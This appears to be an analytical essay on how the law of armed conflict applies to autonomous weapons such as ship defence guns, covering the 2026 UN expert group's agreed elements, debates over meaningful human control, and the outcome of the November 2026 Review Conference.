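### What the law already asks of an attacker

Even the opponents of a treaty accept that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. Its fullest written rules on targeting are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined that protocol, though the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol's definition of "attack" includes violence in defence, so its rules also cover weapons that fire only at incoming threats.

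An attacker must distinguish between civilians and military targets. If it is unclear whether a house or a school serves a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it does not. A building's status depends on what it is when the missile arrives, so the school at Minab was a civilian building regardless of how the database listed it. Whether the attacker has broken the law depends on what the attacker could reasonably have believed from the information available. A reasonable mistake based on old data may therefore be lawful, and the dispute is then usually about whether the attacker checked enough.

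The second duty, proportionality, forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Stale data can distort both sides of this comparison. The advantage may be gone because the target has left, as the Japanese had left Kiska, and civilians may have arrived since the last observation. An airliner flying at 140 metres per second, the speed of Flight 752, covers 4.2 km in 30 seconds, so a 30-second-old radar picture that shows no airliner within 4 km of a target can be wrong.

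Attackers must also take feasible precautions, above all to verify the target. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a planner with three days must check more than a crew with 20 seconds. But the crew's lack of time does not excuse a navy that neglected to test its IFF, load the right codes and plan return routes in the weeks before, when it could have done so. For fighting at sea or in the air, the protocol has a shorter rule requiring "all reasonable precautions", which some lawyers consider slightly weaker.

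An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An attacker can do this only if new information reaches someone who can still stop the weapon. In the 38 seconds before the missile hit, nobody in charge on the Vincennes realised that the aircraft was climbing. An automatic weapon that receives no updates after launch cannot respond to any change.

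These rules protect civilians and others outside the fighting, but generally not an attacker's own side from its mistakes, so the shootdowns of the Tornado in 2003 and the Super Hornet in 2024 fall largely outside them. A treaty based on this law would help friendly pilots only indirectly, for instance by requiring better tests.

### Who verifies when the weapon picks the target

Responsibility for verifying a target is hard to assign when the weapon finds the target itself. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides the duty into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). An attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether that type of object is a lawful target, and confirm that the particular object is of that type. For example, even if rocket launchers are lawful targets, the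 attacker must still confirm that the sensor has found a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van.

These tasks distinguish the errors in earlier cases quite well. The Vincennes crew failed to confirm that the military reply came from the aircraft they were about to attack, while planners at Minab failed to assess how reliable an old label was.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that people cannot hand these legal judgements to a machine. Since an autonomous weapon acts alone once it is on, the user must be satisfied when switching it on that every strike it could make will be lawful. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on target types, duration, area and situations of use.

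Sari objects that no particular target exists at activation, so nobody can verify it then. He argues that if people had to complete every legal judgement beforehand, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. He points out that some weapons already do part of the checking. The Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area looking for enemy radars, compares each signal with a stored library of signals and breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting.

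He describes three ways to comply after activation. The weapon could return the decision to a person, which slows the weapon down. It could make the judgement itself, but current systems cannot judge proportionality. Or it could disengage whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk. The third option is the least technically demanding, but the weapon would still have to detect the civilians. A rule to spare airliners would not have helped Flight 752 unless something had identified the plane as an airliner.

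Sari is right that information about a particular target has to come after activation. The ICRC's limits are still useful because they reduce how much depends on that information being correct. If civilian aircraft enter a weapon's range at random, at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that at least one does so in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−r × t)

Suppose one comes within 5 km every ten hours on average. For aircraft crossing in straight lines, a range ten times as long brings in about ten times as many:

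| Time the weapon stays active | Range of 5 km | Range of 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 63% |
| 24 hours | 91% | Almost 100% |

A captain who switches the gun on for only ten minutes greatly reduces the danger to passing aircraft, but a surprise attack may come while the gun is off, as one did against the Stark.

### The elements of 4 September

Diplomats took years to settle the definition of an autonomous weapon. The June 2026 draft, quoted in Sari (2026), defines it as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Diplomats dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. The word matters because a state might claim that a small human contribution to identification takes its weapon outside the definition.

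Before the group adopted its report, the chair stated for the record how the group understood paragraph 25, which contains the definition. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he explained that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. Presetting a category of targets does not exclude a weapon from the definition if the weapon then selects which objects in that category to attack. The case is different if people have themselves selected a specific group, such as a particular formation. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

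The elements also require "control and human judgement" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to apply the word "human" to both nouns. Diplomats' statements suggest that it did not, so one could argue that some of the control may be technical. Italy's delegate said people exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Türkiye put on record that these terms create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

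The following week, In den Bosch presented the report at a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed the definition of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do. People must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects it is likely to have in different circumstances. An operator who does not know that IFF has failed can hardly meet that requirement. He did not mention a maximum age for target data or a duty to consult a second, independent source.

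Limits on types of target, duration and geographical scope are the least certain part. The group concluded in 2023 that states should set such limits when necessary. The chair did not list them separately when presenting the 2026 elements, though they could fall under measures to reduce risk. The French delegate named limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the issues still missing, along with legal reviews of modified weapons and technical details of testing. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to keep a draft measure ensuring that only a human could change those parameters. Diplomats' statements alone do not show how strictly the agreed wording limits a weapon that stays within its original settings.

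Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The timing at least partly supports this. The document list of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, includes a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption. On the final evening the chair suspended the meeting so that delegates could finish the text. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

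The elements are not binding, and Türkiye accepted the word "must" only on the understanding that it restates duties each state already has. But after disagreeing for a decade about what these weapons are, governments now have an agreed description to work from. The United States praised the definition as flexible and clear, and Austria, despite its complaints, wanted to use it as the starting point for treaty negotiations.

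### How they would treat a ship's gun

A Phalanx in automatic mode almost certainly falls within the definition, because the gun selects which contact in a preset category to shoot. On the chair's reading, it does not matter that the weapon is defensive or that its designers meant it to hit missiles rather than people.

The same gun is harder to classify in manual mode. It can still choose targets, and the chair said that this capability was what mattered, but the crew has picked the object to attack. A navy could argue either way, and a treaty would have to settle the point because one switch changes the mode.

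A weapon that meets the definition is not automatically illegal. The French delegate described a two-part approach that prohibits some uses and regulates others. A gun that a crew can use lawfully against missiles would be regulated. The navy would need to understand the gun's effects and keep enough control and judgement over its use.

It would probably also satisfy the stricter rules that ICRC (2026) proposes for a treaty. The ICRC would ban weapons designed or used to target people directly and restrict the rest to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as warplanes and incoming missiles, whose military character doesn't depend on how they are used.

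But the gun applies that limit to a radar track, and the track can be wrong. A rule allowing it to attack only missiles would not have saved the Learjet off Taiwan, but a limit on when the gun could be switched on might have.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the standard of "meaningful human control". On 18 November the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve such control. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and its director, Richard Moyes, later explained that it requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The user must also have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, and a chance to act in time, and someone must be accountable for the outcome.

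The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed another version in 2018. In their account, a system is under meaningful control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it, and if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands it and its moral consequences.

Under either version, a person who gives the order can still lack control if the data are false. The captain of Gettysburg decided to fire, but he lacked the accurate information that Moyes lists. The standard is therefore more demanding than a rule that a human must approve each shot. It is also harder to write into law, because negotiators would have to decide how accurate the information must be and how much time is enough.

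Sari calls the phrase an abstraction that gives little guidance in concrete cases. He prefers to ask which tasks people have delegated and whether the weapon performs them well enough. If governments cannot agree on details, he would have them refer generally to appropriate human involvement without defining it, since a poor definition might mislead them for years. That is a sensible approach to drafting, but it would let each government approve its own practice.

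Bode and Watts think that many air-defence crews have control in name only, and that decades of use have quietly set a precedent for what governments regard as acceptable. If a treaty accepts the supervision of a Phalanx as meaningful, a government could claim that the same limited supervision is enough for a weapon that searches a city for targets.

One reply, close to the position of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2020, is that people control such a gun mainly in advance, by choosing its mode, its speed limits, and where and when it is used. Against a missile arriving at 900 metres per second, this may be the only way to control it. A city contains far more things that the weapon could mistake for a target than an empty patch of sea does, so accepting its use at sea need not mean accepting its use in a city.

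This reply is convincing only if the crew has matched the settings to the surroundings and can tell when the surroundings change. The Taiwanese captain made all the advance choices, but his crew was not properly watching the jet. Bode and Watts are therefore right that having a stop button and an operator does not amount to control. Their objection is a better reason to demand working displays, trained crews and tight limits than to abandon the standard.

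### Who wants a binding treaty

The ICRC wants a binding treaty because users may be unable to predict or limit what these weapons do. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, agreed and added other reasons: unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. The groups feared that armed forces would make these weapons routine before any rules existed, and asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

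Austria argued for legal clarity rather than many national interpretations. South Africa and Switzerland also wanted negotiations. Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments, and South Africa wanted to keep the talks inside the convention. Ukraine, which is using new automatic weapons in a war, supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to LB.ua.

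Support grew quickly during the year. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted over 40 states ready to negotiate from the rolling text at the start of a March session and over 70 by its end. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that 66 of these were parties to the convention. Its count of states supporting a binding instrument had reached 98 by the middle of the November conference, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These counts come from campaigners, and press reports range from about 100 to more than 100.

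In October the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. According to Anews, the ICRC said 163 states supported that call, which would be about 84% of the United Nations' 193 members. The resolution does not oblige any of them to sign a treaty, and even a large majority in the General Assembly cannot override a single objection at the Geneva talks.

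### Who opposes one

Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm under humanitarian law, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. More precise weapons might well spare some civilians, but the makers of new automatic weapons publish few independently tested error rates, so there is little evidence of how often this would happen.

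The United States asked for a mandate of several years, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges of national practice, but it did not reject every future instrument. It argued that the experts still needed to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The Patriot's incomplete software update shows that those questions are real. A long technical process would also delay any binding limit. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States opposed such a limit in November. Infocom, a Greek outlet, names Israel as another opponent.

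Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It also did not want to share source code or training data. This makes verification difficult, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily tell from the outside whether a gun's software will wait for approval. India warned against stigmatising new technology and noted that states live in different "security realities". It favoured more discussion and wanted governments to share their experience of applying the agreed elements.

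A state that opposes a protocol has reasons to block it rather than let others adopt it and then refuse to join. A widely accepted protocol can create political pressure and may influence customary law, which can bind states that have not signed it. Türkiye was careful to deny that the elements reflect settled customary law.

### The Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Diplomats told reporters that Russia's objections over procedure had forced the conference to cancel some formal sessions. The same disputes kept it from reviewing how states were applying the convention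 and its existing protocols.

The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties therefore agreed to "develop" an instrument, though other reports give the word as "elaborate". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

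Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Infocom quotes a diplomat from a country that wants new law, who found the outcome disappointing but thought it could have been much worse.

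The new mandate goes further than the last one, since the group must now work towards an instrument rather than just list its possible elements. The wording may matter less than the voting rule, because even with a mandate to negotiate, any party could still have blocked the final text.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum, where a majority could start negotiations. Supporters could also follow the precedent of landmines. After talks under the convention failed to produce a total ban on anti-personnel mines, a group of states negotiated one separately and opened it for signature in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

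The landmine treaty stigmatised a weapon that many armies could give up, but automatic ship defences would be much harder to give up. A treaty regulating them would depend partly on navies sharing what they know about failures. South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work between forums. Negotiating outside the convention could produce stronger rules sooner, but those rules might not apply to the countries that make and use most of these weapons.
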